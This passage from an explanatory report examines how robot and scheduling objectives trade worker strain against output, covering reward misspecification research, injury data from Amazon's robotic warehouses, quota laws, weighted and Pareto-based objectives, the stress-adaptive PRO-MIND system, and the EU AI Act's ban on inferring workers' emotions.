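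Averages can also hide times when the worker has to hurry. This happens in the example cell when the scheduler catches up after a stop, yet the average for the shift is still 30 seconds a housing. Bora found that an average hid a much larger failure while training a simulated humanoid to lift a leg. The training program made the movement harder whenever the error, averaged over ten joints and the whole movement, was below about 14 degrees. The average stayed near 4 degrees even though the hip was missing its target by 59 degrees and the robot never properly stood on one leg. Bora solved this by checking the worst error instead, which for the cell would mean checking the shortest time the worker had for any housing.

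Most of these shifts follow from the definitions of the measures, and direct measurements of the burden on the person are harder to find. One comes from a simulation in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), where a robot learned to scratch a patient's itch. The robot scored well on the task's standard measure, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Although this was a care task, a factory handover could fail in the same way if the score measures whether the part arrived but not how hard the arm pushed.

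### Mistakes in hand-written objectives

The scratching robot used reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and learns the behaviour that earns the most total reward. The reward function is the rule that assigns the reward at each step, and writing one is hard even for specialists.

Knox and colleagues examined reward functions from published research on self-driving cars. For the nine functions that allowed it, they compared the scores for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. Seven gave the crash the higher score. None of the nine required safer driving than the team's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, though one was for a racing game. In all eight cases where researchers explained how they designed their function, they had adjusted it by trial and error until the car's behaviour looked satisfactory.

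In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues had 30 people trained in reinforcement learning write reward functions for a very simple task. An agent on a small grid had to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and the food and water were in different corners. In at least one layout, the best solution to 53% of the participants' functions was not the intended behaviour. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the functions worked, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only a layout with adjacent corners would have missed many of the failures.

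The usual mistake was to rank situations by how good they seemed, without considering how rewards add up over time. One participant gave the agent 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. That ranking is sensible, but the best strategy under the full set of rewards was to stand at the water and drink forever. A factory scheduler that earned a little credit for every second the arm was moving could go wrong in the same way, by favouring long movements over finished housings. Because written objectives are unreliable, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should treat its objective as evidence of what the designer wants.

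These were research projects and a laboratory exercise, so we can't use their failure rates to estimate how often factory objectives are wrong. We also shouldn't expect better optimisers to solve the problem. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), found cases where an agent's behaviour changed abruptly once it became capable enough, and its performance on the true goal dropped sharply. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical paper from the same period, concludes that a proxy must meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimise.

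Language models can now write reward functions, and these typically score much higher than those written by people. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared several such methods and assessed whether the resulting behaviour was what people wanted. On the walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 trained controllers reached at least 75% of the standard score, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two controllers by hand that got comparable scores by hopping backwards or rocking in place, so the scoring was at fault as well as the training. The only two raters were both authors, but most other people would probably also say that hopping backwards is not walking.

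After Bora removed the penalty for twisting the waist, the humanoid walked over rough ground with its waist turned to its 45-degree limit the whole time. It earned a higher logged reward than the corrected version (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% against 5.3%). This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, in that an omitted quantity went to its limit while the recorded figures improved. The mechanism needn't be the same, since Bora's explanation requires only that twisting further always helps the rest of the objective slightly. Both of these recent studies used simulated robots, so they are evidence about what optimisers do with a flawed objective, not about conditions in factories.

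*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping sources of such failures. Either the reward is wrong, or the designer has left out a constraint on the environment. In the example cell, the employer could correct the reward by adding strain to the objective, or add a constraint by capping the rate at 120 while still maximising housings.

### Do comfort and output rise together?

Using productivity as a stand-in for good work may matter little in practice if comfortable workers are also productive, because an employer who pursues output would then look after them too.

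There is good evidence that productivity and good work can improve together. In *An NMPC-ECBF Framework for Dynamic Motion Planning and Execution* (2023), a robot helped a person with a screwdriving task. When the robot predicted the person's movements instead of waiting for the person to finish, both spent less time idle and the task took 14.6 seconds instead of 19.0. Giving workers more control can help too. MH&L News' *Robots, With Humans in Tow, Are More Productive* (2024) reports that order picking was 8.3% more productive when people led the robots than when the robots led.

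In a conveyor study by Neves and colleagues, a robot made the job easier on the body but a minute longer. They also found a lower mental workload, and thought the benefits worth the extra time.

These results are compatible. A badly organised cell wastes the worker's effort, and removing that waste can benefit everyone. Once it is gone, an obvious way to increase output further is for the worker to work harder. The objection is therefore most convincing for new or poorly designed cells. Unfortunately, those are also the cells where an employer is likely to be judging whether units per hour is a good target.

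Even when a change removes waste, someone has to decide what to do with the time it saves. A worker repeating the screwdriving task without a break could do it about 189 times an hour at 19.0 seconds each, or about 247 times at 14.6 seconds. If the employer keeps the target at 189, the worker gets an extra 4.4 seconds each time. Raising the target to 247 gives the employer 30% more output, but the worker does 30% more screwdriving with fewer pauses.

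## Work pace and injuries in robotic warehouses

Amazon began bringing robots into its warehouses in 2014, and since then it has had to decide what to do with the time they save. In a conventional warehouse, a worker called a picker walks between the shelves to collect the items in each order. *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (2024) classes this walking as "motion waste", a term from lean manufacturing. At Amazon's robotic sites, mobile robots carry the shelves to the picker, who stands at a workstation and takes out the items.

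### How the pace rises

The pace of the work is different from the robots' speed, because a picker served by a queue of slow robots can always have the next shelf ready, while a picker served by one fast robot may have to wait for it.

Suppose a picker working without robots handles 100 items an hour, spending 24 seconds per item walking and 12 seconds reaching for it, scanning it and putting it in a bin. The walking tires the legs but rests the arms and shoulders for 40 minutes of every hour. If robots bring the shelves to the picker, handling 100 items takes only 20 minutes, and a manager is more likely to raise the target than to leave the picker idle for the other 40. At 300 items an hour, the picker reaches and turns without a pause, three times as often as before, even though no single movement is faster or heavier.

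The increases at Amazon seem to have been at least this large. Carrier Management (2020), summarising an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, put the expected rate at about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and as many as 400 in robotic ones. The Senate HELP Committee's majority staff interviewed 135 Amazon workers for *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024). Pickers at robotic sites reported targets of 350 to 450 items an hour, or one every eight to ten seconds.

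These targets come from software that warehouse managers use, not from the robots. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) explains that the software generates productivity rates and a real-time pace, which managers compare with data from workers' handheld devices. Some Amazon workstations have a timer that restarts with every scan. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less over the whole shift. Time spent stretching, using the toilet or dealing with a faulty machine counted towards the average, so the worker had to go faster after a break to make up for it. Another worker told the committee's staff that when workers met the target, managers would "push you to beat your best number".

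### Fewer severe injuries, more of the others

The most informative study of the consequences is *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), published in the labour relations journal *ILR Review*. They used annual injury records from 2016 to 2020 for 141 Amazon fulfilment centres, the warehouses that store goods and pack orders. Robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries, defined as those that made workers miss days of work, but 77% more non-severe ones.

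*Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, a summary from Greenwood's university, George Mason, gives broken bones and traumatic falls as examples of severe injuries. Non-severe injuries include sprains, strains and repetitive motion problems, which often lead to lighter duties. The term "non-severe" can mislead, because it includes a shoulder injury that hurts for years if the worker never takes a day off for it.

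Both results fit the mechanism above. The robots took over long walks and heavy lifting, and the work that remained was faster and more repetitive. To test whether pace was responsible, Burtch and colleagues looked at the busiest periods, such as Black Friday and Amazon's Prime Day sale. They used a method called difference-in-differences-in-differences, which makes three subtractions. With invented weekly numbers, it works like this:

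1. At robotic sites, strains and sprains rise from 10 in a normal week to 16 in a peak week, an increase of 6.
2. Cuts, fractures and bruises at the same sites rise from 5 to 6. Subtracting this increase of 1 leaves 5, and removes whatever makes all injuries more common in a busy week, such as longer hours.
3. At sites without robots, the same calculation gives 1. Subtracting that leaves 4, and removes whatever makes strains in particular more common at peak times everywhere.

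The remaining 4 are extra strains and sprains specific to robotic sites at peak times. Burtch and colleagues found an increase of this kind and concluded that the faster pace explains at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries. Their method can't rule out every other cause. For example, the result would look the same if robotic sites hired more inexperienced staff for the peak and those staff were especially prone to strains.

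The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People at robotic sites described the job as "not physically exhausting" and better than working at an older site. But they reported pick rates two to three times higher in some cases, and work so repetitive that some burned out or "zoned out". A worker could therefore reasonably prefer the robotic site and still be more likely to suffer a strain there.

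The 40% and 77% figures are associations, and Amazon didn't choose at random which sites to automate. According to the committee's staff, the sites that may use robots store smaller items, while larger items go elsewhere. Lighter goods might account for some of the difference in severe injuries, and small items are also quicker to pick. This problem affects the comparison at peak times less, because a site stores much the same kind of goods in busy and quiet weeks.

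### Why other figures disagree

Reveal found from internal Amazon records that the serious injury rate was 50% higher at robotic sites, Engadget reported. In reports from 2021 and 2022, the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, also found higher injury rates at robotic sites. The reports used data for 2017 to 2020, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that draws on the BBC. But Amazon has said that its robotic sites had lower injury rates than its other sites in 2022, and Retail Brew (2023) gave the company's figures.

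| Analysis | Years | Injuries counted | Rate at robotic sites compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | Days off work | 40% lower |
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | No days off work | 77% higher |
| Reveal | 2016–2019 | Days off work or restricted duties | 50% higher |
| Amazon | 2022 | Days off work | 18% lower |
| Amazon | 2022 | All recordable injuries | 15% lower |

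"Recordable" injuries are the widest category, and US employers must report them to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator. A work injury is recordable if it leads to days off, restricted duties or a transfer, medical treatment beyond first aid, loss of consciousness or death.

Much of the disagreement comes from workers whom the company puts on light duty. The union coalition counts them as seriously injured, as The Verge explained, whereas Burtch and colleagues count them as non-severe. An invented example shows how both can be right:

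| Injuries per 100 workers | Without robots | With robots |
|---|---|---|
| Days off work | 4 | 2.4 |
| Light duty, no days off | 2 | 5 |
| Other recordable injuries | 2 | 2.1 |

Injuries with days off fall by 40% and the rest rise by about 77%, as Burtch and colleagues found. But serious injuries, as the coalition defines them, rise by 23%, from 6 to 7.4. The company also partly decides whether an injured worker gets time off or light duty. The coalition's data showed Amazon moving towards light duty over the years, which reduces the number of injuries with days off even if just as many people get hurt.

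Amazon's figures are harder to explain by definitions. Its lower rate of injuries with days off at sites with robots agrees with the study, but its lower total rate does not. If the study's percentages still held in 2022, injuries with days off would have to outnumber all others by nearly four to one at sites without robots for the total to be 15% lower. That seems unlikely, because Amazon was making more use of light duty.

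The years studied may explain some of the remaining difference. Amazon's robotic sites may have become safer by 2022, since the company says it has improved its workstations. The earlier period was also unusual, because Amazon's overall injury rate was exceptionally high in 2019 and the company made changes in 2020 that reduced the pressure on warehouse workers during the pandemic, according to the Strategic Organizing Center.

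Whether a robotic site looks safer or more dangerous can also depend on which sites it is compared with. Burtch and colleagues studied only fulfilment centres, but Amazon also runs other kinds of site, such as delivery stations. Comparisons between companies have a similar problem. Amazon recorded 6.54 injuries per 100 workers in 2023 and compared itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees, where the average was 5.4. The average for all warehouses was 4.8. The committee's staff pointed out that Amazon employed nearly 80% of the people who worked in those large warehouses, so most of the comparison group was Amazon's own workforce.

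In the newest figures, from October 2026, InternetUA quotes Amazon as saying that its recordable injury rate has fallen 43% worldwide since 2019 and its rate of injuries with time off has fallen 70%. Amazon also dismissed its critics' data as outdated. Its own figures don't settle the question, because they cover the whole company and don't compare sites with and without robots. They also start from 2019, a bad year. In the committee's US figures, the recordable rate fell by about 27% between 2019 and 2023, but by only about 10% between 2017 and 2023.

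The Strategic Organizing Center's more recent report, *Same Day Injury* (2024), has the same limitation, because it compares employers that differ in much more than their use of robots. It put Amazon's serious injury rate in 2023 at 6.1 per 100 workers, against 3.0 at other companies' warehouses, and found that injuries rose by as much as 59% around peak periods.

The official counts also depend on what employers record. The committee's staff argued that Amazon's on-site first aid centres delay referrals to outside doctors, which keeps some injuries out of the figures. Gutelius and Pinto's *Pain Points* surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers, and 41% reported having been injured. We can't compare that directly with an annual rate, but it is a reason to treat the official numbers as a minimum.

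### Was it the robot or the quota?

As far as these sources show, the shelf robots brought the right shelf to the right person, as their designers intended. Management set the target of 400 items an hour. Of the four layers of control described earlier, the most likely source of the strains is the top layer, management targets, rather than the motion planner or the safety controller.

Leif Jentoft, who co-founded a company that makes robotic picking arms, made a similar point to Supply Chain Dive. He blamed the pressure on promises of fast delivery and described robots as a way to keep those promises without pressuring workers. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and he omits that the robots made the quota of 400 items an hour possible, even though they didn't set it. Nobody could have reached that many items an hour on foot.

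This also makes the effects of robots and quotas hard to separate. Ideally, researchers would compare sites with and without robots at both low and high quotas. But high quotas are impossible without robots, and low quotas with robots are probably rare because employers buy robots to raise output. Most of the available data therefore compare low-quota sites without robots to high-quota sites with them. Better evidence would come from changing the quota without changing the robots, or installing robots without changing the quota.

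Amazon came close to the first of these in 2020. During the pandemic it temporarily stopped disciplining workers who missed their speed targets and gave workers more time off. An internal team called Project Soteria found that both policies reduced the risk of injury and asked the company to keep them. Senior leaders refused because they worried about productivity and on-time delivery. The robots presumably worked the same way before and after, so the finding suggests that enforcing a quota causes injuries even when the robots don't change. This evidence is weaker than a trial because the pandemic changed many other things. Amazon has called the Soteria paper "analytically unsound", according to Common Dreams, and a second internal team attributed the injuries to workers' "frailty". The committee's report also relies heavily on workers' accounts, since Amazon handed over only 285 documents.

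According to the committee's staff, Amazon's leaders told the Soteria team to stop looking for ways to reduce injuries and to look instead for ways to "maximize rates/productivity" without increasing injuries. Avoiding an increase in injuries became a constraint, where reducing them had been the objective. This change can matter because an analyst who only has to avoid an increase can accept the current number of injuries indefinitely, instead of looking for ways to reduce it.

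In 2021, another internal study, Project Elderwand, estimated that pickers' risk of lower-back injury increases beyond 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, according to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. If each item counts as one movement, a picker working at 400 items an hour would reach that limit within five hours, while one working at the old rate of 100 an hour would not reach it during the shift. Amazon didn't adopt the limit. The committee's staff attribute this to concern about the effect on customers, whereas Amazon says a pilot showed the proposed intervention was "ineffective", according to Carrier Management (2024).

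The injury figures can themselves become a proxy objective. A company that judges safety by days off work would conclude from the study by Burtch and colleagues that robots are a success, and could raise the pace further without seeing any harm reflected in that figure.

### From shelf robots to shared benches

Most of Amazon's robots are mobile and carry shelves, and many of them drive inside fenced areas that pickers stay out of. Work with a fenced-off robot is not a collaborative application, because the person and the robot don't share a space. The warehouse data are therefore of limited use for understanding an arm that works at the same bench as a person. For example, they don't cover the risk of the arm hitting someone.

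The effect on pace should carry over better, since it doesn't depend on the worker touching the robot or being near it. It only requires that the robot take over the part of the job that gave the worker a rest, and that someone then raise the target. In the example cell, a worker who used to fetch each housing from a rack would lose that walk once the arm arrived.

The size of the effect could be quite different on a factory bench, though. Even at 180 housings an hour, the worker in the example cell handles fewer than half as many items as a picker at 400, but fastening a housing may take more force than lifting a small item off a shelf. Power and force limiting also slows many shared-space arms, which restricts how far a manager can raise the pace. Some arms wait for the worker to press a button, as in the conveyor study. It would be a mistake to apply the 77% to a factory bench, but it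 is reasonable to expect more strains wherever a robot removes pauses and the employer fills them with more of the same movement.

Amazon may soon provide more relevant evidence, because it plans to more than double the number of its robot arms in 2026. Its newer Vulcan system handles items on the highest and lowest shelves, which workers would otherwise need a ladder or an awkward posture to reach. This should prevent some injuries, but it also leaves workers with the items that are quickest to pick, so the overall effect on injuries will again depend on how the target changes.

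### Laws on warehouse quotas

By December 2024, four US states had passed laws that require warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and the penalties for missing them. The Warehouse Worker Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2024, would extend this requirement nationwide. It would also forbid quotas that prevent workers from following health and safety standards or leave them too little time to walk to the toilet and use it. According to The Nation (2024), the bill would ban employers from tracking the seconds between a worker's scans.

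Disclosure makes a quota easier to challenge but doesn't limit the pace. The rule about toilet breaks limits it only slightly. A picker with a target of 400 items an hour has to handle 3,600 in nine working hours. If the picker spends 20 minutes of that time on two trips to the toilet, catching up would mean working at about 415 an hour. An employer could comply by lowering the total to about 3,470 and leaving the rate at 400. Project Elderwand's limit of 1,940 movements would cut the total by nearly half.

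The rule about health and safety standards could have a larger effect, but only if there is a standard for repetitive work. For decades, OSHA has needed authorisation from Congress to create ergonomic standards. The bill would require OSHA to write one, which may do more to protect workers' shoulders and backs than the provisions that mention quotas.

Employers can also dispute what counts as a quota. When California fined Amazon nearly $6 million over warehouse quotas in June 2024, the company replied that it doesn't have "fixed quotas". The committee's staff agreed that the targets vary between sites, jobs and days, but found that Amazon disciplines workers who miss them. Some sites also rank workers against their colleagues. Ranking can raise the pace without a set target, because each person who speeds up makes everyone else look slower.

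Regulators enforce these laws. In addition to the fine in California, workers at a New York warehouse won a state investigation into whether Amazon had ignored safety laws, according to Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*. But enforcement doesn't show that people now work more slowly or get hurt less often. Researchers could test this by comparing similar robotic sites in states with and without a quota law, before and after it took effect, and counting injuries that led to light duty as well as those that led to days off.

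## Weighing worker welfare against output

Quota laws regulate employers, but engineers can also change the robot by adding the worker's strain to the objective that its scheduler or planner optimises. The pace of work then depends on the numerical weight given to strain, which someone has to choose.

### How a weight sets the pace

Because an optimiser needs a single score, an engineer who wants it to consider both output and strain has to combine the two. The usual method is to multiply one of them by a weight, the number that fixes how much of one goal the robot gives up for another. In the example cell, where x is the number of housings per hour and x²/240 is the strain cost, the score becomes

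S(x) = x − w × x²/240

Without a weight, the best pace was 120. The weight multiplies the strain that each extra housing adds, so the best pace becomes 120/w.

| Weight w | Housings per hour | Seconds for each | Housings in eight hours | Strain cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100 | 36 | 800 | 41.7 |
| 1 | 120 | 30 | 960 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 150 | 24 | 1,200 | 93.75 |
| 2/3 or less | 180 | 20 | 1,440 | 135 |

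Lowering w from 1 to 0.8 cuts the time for each housing by six seconds and raises the strain cost by 56%. The worker would have trouble finding out why the day had become harder, because the setting may be one line in a configuration file and nobody has announced a new target.

When w is two-thirds or less, the arm runs at its top speed and the weight makes no difference. An employer who set w to 0.5 could truthfully claim that the robot takes strain into account, although the worker's day would be the same with w at 0.

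The choice of units can further obscure how much weight each goal gets. Output and strain have different scales, so engineers often divide each by its largest possible value to make both run from 0 to 1. In the example cell, the largest values are 180 and 135, and equal weights give a best pace of 90. If the employer buys an arm that can deliver 240 an hour, both largest values become 240, and the same equal weights give a pace of 120. The worker has to go a third faster although nobody changed the weights. Equal weights are therefore equal only relative to the chosen scales. For the same reason, nobody can judge the weights in the layout study mentioned earlier without knowing how its designers scaled cycle time and ergonomics.

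### Choosing from the best available trade-offs

Engineers can put off choosing a weight by first working out the Pareto front, the set of options in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. In the example cell, making 60 housings an hour with a badly placed tray is not on the front, because moving the tray would allow more output for the same strain. Once the tray is in the right place, every pace up to 180 an hour is on the front.

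The front excludes wasteful options and shows how much strain rises with output among the rest. Going from 120 to 150 housings an hour adds 33.75 to strain, and going from 150 to 180 adds another 41.25. The front doesn't determine which increases in output are worth the added strain.

Looking at the whole front can also reveal options that no weight would select. Suppose a cell has three possible layouts, with outputs of 100, 130 and 160 an hour and strain costs of 20, 60 and 80. No layout beats another on both counts. But the middle layout scores higher than the first only if w, the weight on strain, is below 0.75, and higher than the last only if w is above 1.5, so no weight selects it. A manager whose customers want 130 an hour might still prefer it.

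### PRO-MIND, a robot that responds to stress

PRO-MIND, the system that Lagomarsino and colleagues built at the Italian Institute of Technology, uses a Pareto front to adapt a robot arm to the person beside it. The stress-against-output game described earlier changes only the robot's pace, whereas PRO-MIND also changes its path. It works in four steps:

1. **Attention.** A camera tracks the worker's body and the direction of the head. The software calculates a score from 0 to 1 for how directly the worker is facing the robot's gripper.
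2. **Mental effort.** From the same images, the software measures how often the worker glances at the robot, how long they look at their own task and how often they return to the instructions when there is nothing new to read. It combines these into a second score from 0 to 1.
3. **Safety zones.** The robot stops if it is heading towards the worker and enters the inner zone. The radius of this zone is 25 centimetres when the worker is fully attentive to the robot and 40 when they are not attentive at all. An outer zone grows with mental effort, up to one metre, and the robot bends its path to stay outside it.
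4. **Speed and smoothness.** Before work starts, the software finds the best trade-offs between finishing quickly and moving smoothly. It measures smoothness by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. It keeps 15 of these trade-offs and starts with the eighth. A chest strap records the worker's heartbeats, and every 30 seconds the software checks the average interval between them. If the interval shortens and is below the worker's resting value, the robot moves more slowly and smoothly. If it lengthens and is outside the range that indicates stress, the robot speeds up. The robot also slows by one step if the camera picks up restless movements or the worker touching their own body.

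The thresholds in the fourth step set the balance between welfare and output, although the design has no explicit weight that an employer could look up. With the published settings, an interval that lengthens by 40 milliseconds can make the robot four steps faster, while one that shortens by 40 milliseconds makes it only one step slower, unless the camera also detects stress. Lagomarsino and colleagues based these settings on earlier measurements of people at rest and under stress, but the settings still favour output.

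### What the experiments found

The participants were 24 students and research staff, with an average age of 28. In the first experiment, they put boxes in front of the robot, which stamped them. The researchers then replayed the recorded human movements in simulation with two other safety methods that slow the robot when a person is near. Ten boxes took about 222 seconds with PRO-MIND, compared with 284 and 237 with the other methods and 221 with nobody there. PRO-MIND also kept a larger minimum distance from the person. But the replay can't capture how people might have moved differently beside a robot that behaved differently. The researchers leave safety-rated sensors and full compliance with the technical specification for collaborative robots to future work.

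The second experiment tested the whole system. Participants picked out recyclable items and handed them to the robot for sorting. Each completed ten boxes in each of three conditions: the fastest trajectory, the smoothest one, and PRO-MIND's adaptation. Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2022) had made a similar comparison with an earlier version of the system, which used only heartbeat data and did not change the robot's path. In that study, *Robot Trajectory Adaptation to Optimise the Trade-off between Human Cognitive Ergonomics*, 12 volunteers filled boxes with the robot for ten minutes in each condition.

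| Study and condition | Boxes per minute | Errors per box | Boxes per minute without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, fastest | 1.28 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 2022, smoothest | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 2022, adaptive | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 2024, fastest | 2.17 | 0.27 | 1.58 |
| 2024, smoothest | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| 2024, adaptive | 1.64 | 0.02 | 1.61 |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes each error spoils one box. On that assumption, the adaptive robot was the most productive in 2022 and about level with the fastest in 2024, so a manager who counted only finished boxes would have picked the wrong setting. The comparison slightly favors the adaptive robot, because the researchers also recorded an error when a participant didn't put an object down in time for the robot to collect it. This is more likely with a faster robot, even if the person works just as carefully.

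Participants in the 2024 study reported less mental demand, effort and time pressure with the adaptive robot than with the fastest one. They found the smoothest robot frustrating, and more than half called it unnecessarily slow. The heart readings indicated significantly more stress with the fastest robot than with the other two.

These results are good evidence that a robot at top speed is hard to work with and a very slow one is annoying. They are weaker evidence that measuring stress helps, because neither study tested a robot at a constant medium speed, which might have done just as well without a camera or a chest strap. The software also used the heart readings to set the speed, so the questionnaires are more independent evidence of a benefit. Ten boxes at the adaptive rate took about six minutes, which is too short to show what would happen over a shift.

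### The human-effort factor

The same kind of number appears when software divides a job between a person and a robot. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, describe MICoBot, a mobile robot that discusses with a person who should do which step. It compares two costs for each step:

Cost of giving the step to the person = α × (person's time) / p

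Cost of giving it to the robot = robot's expected time, including time lost to failures

Here α is the human-effort factor, which sets how much a second of the person's time counts relative to a second of the robot's, and p is the estimated probability that the person will agree to help. The lift from an earlier section takes the worker 6 seconds or the robot 9. If the worker is certain to agree, the software gives them the lift whenever α is below 1.5. Yu and colleagues set α to 10 in their trials with people, so the worker's 6 seconds would count as 60 and the robot would do the lift. To illustrate the method, they also ran a simulation with α at 0.3, and the software began by giving the person all five steps of the task.

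The formula counts effort only as time. Six seconds of lifting a heavy casting would count the same as six seconds of sticking on a label, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they need a better definition. Dividing by p also makes a step count as more effort when it is assigned to a person who often refuses, so that person gets fewer steps. This side effect matters more in a factory than in a home. If a factory used the formula to share work among several people, the most cooperative ones would end up with the most to do.

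### Welfare scores are proxies too

Even a perfectly chosen weight is applied to a measurement, which can be a poor guide to how the worker is doing. PRO-MIND's main stress signal, the average interval between heartbeats, contains the same information as the average heart rate, so coffee, a warm room or a walk to the storeroom can change it. Fant-Male and Pieters (2025) covered 80 studies in *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* and noted that stress is subjective, so objective measurements may miss part of it. They also reported that people are more stressed when they first approach and program a robot, and that this stress fades. A controller like PRO-MIND would therefore probably speed the robot up as a new worker got used to it.

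Posture scores can also miss how often a worker repeats a movement. Suppose software scores each handover by the angles of the worker's joints, with higher scores for worse postures, and a better handover point lowers the score from 5 to 4. If the employer then raises the pace from 120 to 180 housings an hour, the average score is still a fifth better than before. But the hourly total has risen from 600 to 720, so the worker's shoulder is probably worse off.

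A fatigue threshold, such as the one in Dhar and Saha's warehouse model, does not account for differences in fatigue below the limit. Reducing fatigue can also make something else worse. Fant-Male and Pieters describe a polishing experiment in which a high level of robot assistance helped people recover from fatigue but made them less aware of what was going on around them, a drawback that a fatigue score would not have recorded.

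Workers can also learn what the software responds to. Since PRO-MIND slows the robot when it detects enough signs of stress, including self-touching, a worker who wanted a slower robot could try scratching their face. This might be a reasonable form of self-defence, but it would make the stress score less accurate.

### When an easier job means a faster one

Lagomarsino and colleagues designed PRO-MIND to raise productivity as far as possible without a dangerous increase in stress. When a participant's heart readings suggested that they were relaxed, the robot moved faster. The software thus treats calm as spare capacity, so a worker who has become good at the job, or is having an easy morning, gets more work.

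A weighted objective can have the same effect even if the weight is fair and the strain measurement is perfect. Suppose the employer in the example cell buys a better screwdriver that cuts the strain by 20% at any pace. The strain cost is now x²/300, and with w still at 1, the best pace rises from 120 to 150.

| | Old screwdriver | New screwdriver, same pace | New screwdriver, best pace |
|---|---|---|---|
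| Housings per hour | 120 | 120 | 150 |
| Strain cost | 60 | 48 | 75 |
| Output minus strain cost | 60 | 72 | 75 |

The tool meant to help the worker leaves them with 25% more strain than before. This result is correct under the optimiser's objective, because the total in the bottom row is higher than at the old pace. But the employer gets the 30 extra housings while the worker bears the extra strain. It would be fair for the employer to share the gain through higher pay or shorter shifts, but the objective doesn't require this, and Riso and Adascalitei found no such pay rises. Capping strain at its old level would prevent this outcome, because the robot could speed up only until strain returned to that level.

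### The cost in privacy

A robot can respond to a worker's state only if something measures it. PRO-MIND needs a camera pointed at the worker's face and upper body, a chest strap, and a recording of each person's heartbeat at rest. The same data could help a manager work out who tires early, who is anxious and perhaps who is ill.

Designers can reduce this risk by keeping less data. The arm needs to know only whether to go faster or slower, so the software could delete each reading within a minute and keep nothing under the worker's name. The worker would still have to trust that it did. Some researchers are moving toward keeping more data. Fant-Male and Pieters describe "human digital twins", computer models of individual workers that draw on data about their physical condition, skills and performance over time.

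Monitoring can also cause some of the stress it is supposed to detect. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* mention that continuous monitoring with wearable devices may increase stress at work.

### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Recital 44*, part of the Act's official explanation, justifies the ban by citing the imbalance of power at work and the technology's intrusiveness. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission announced enforcement would begin on 2 August 2026.

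The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, but the Commission interprets that term broadly to include heartbeats, electrocardiograms, eye tracking and body movements. Both of PRO-MIND's sensors therefore collect biometric data. Whether a system is legal then depends on what it infers and why.

| What the system infers, and why | Position under the Commission's guidance |
|---|---|
| Fatigue, to prevent accidents | Outside the ban, because fatigue is a physical state |
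| Where the worker is looking | Probably outside, unless the system uses it to infer something like anxiety or boredom |
| Stress, where it creates a specific danger, such as near dangerous machines | Allowed under the safety exception, within strict limits |
| Stress in general, to look after well-being | Banned |
| Stress, to set the pace of work | Not addressed directly, but probably banned |

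The exception is narrow. The European Commission expects employers to show an objective need and to consider whether a less intrusive method would work. They also can't use the data for anything else, such as judging a worker's performance. PRO-MIND's wider safety zone for a distracted worker has a good chance of qualifying, but its rule for speeding up when the worker is calm does not, because it serves output. Using stress data collected for safety to raise the pace would be a second purpose.

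If an employer has limited a robot arm's force so that contact is harmless, it is hard to argue that a stressed worker beside it is in specific danger. The exception therefore fits heavy, fast robots better than the light ones that people most often work close to.

Suppliers may be tempted to describe stress as fatigue, since the same heart readings can support either label. The Commission warns against avoiding the ban by calling an emotion an attitude, and would presumably object to this too. It is also unclear whether a simple rule that compares heart readings with a threshold is an AI system. The guidance doesn't settle such questions because, as the Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), it is not binding and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision.

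The strongest complaint about the ban is that it may stop a robot from slowing down for a stressed worker, while an employer who doesn't measure stress can run the same robot at full speed. That is a real drawback if stress sensing turns out to help. But the experiments so far haven't compared stress sensing with a sensible fixed speed or a speed dial that the worker controls, neither of which requires monitoring the worker's heartbeat.

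Systems that infer emotions and qualify for the exception count as high-risk and must meet further requirements. According to Xinhua, the EU has postponed these requirements until December 2027 for certain systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

### Who should set the weight?

In practice, whoever configures the software often decides how to weigh worker welfare against output, and that person may differ from the worker in expertise as well as interests. Lagomarsino and colleagues summarise an experiment by Pantano and colleagues in which people chose between four ways of arranging a task with a robot. Robotics experts put team efficiency ahead of ergonomics, while novices tried to reduce their own effort. An integrator who relies on personal judgement may therefore give strain less weight than the workers would.

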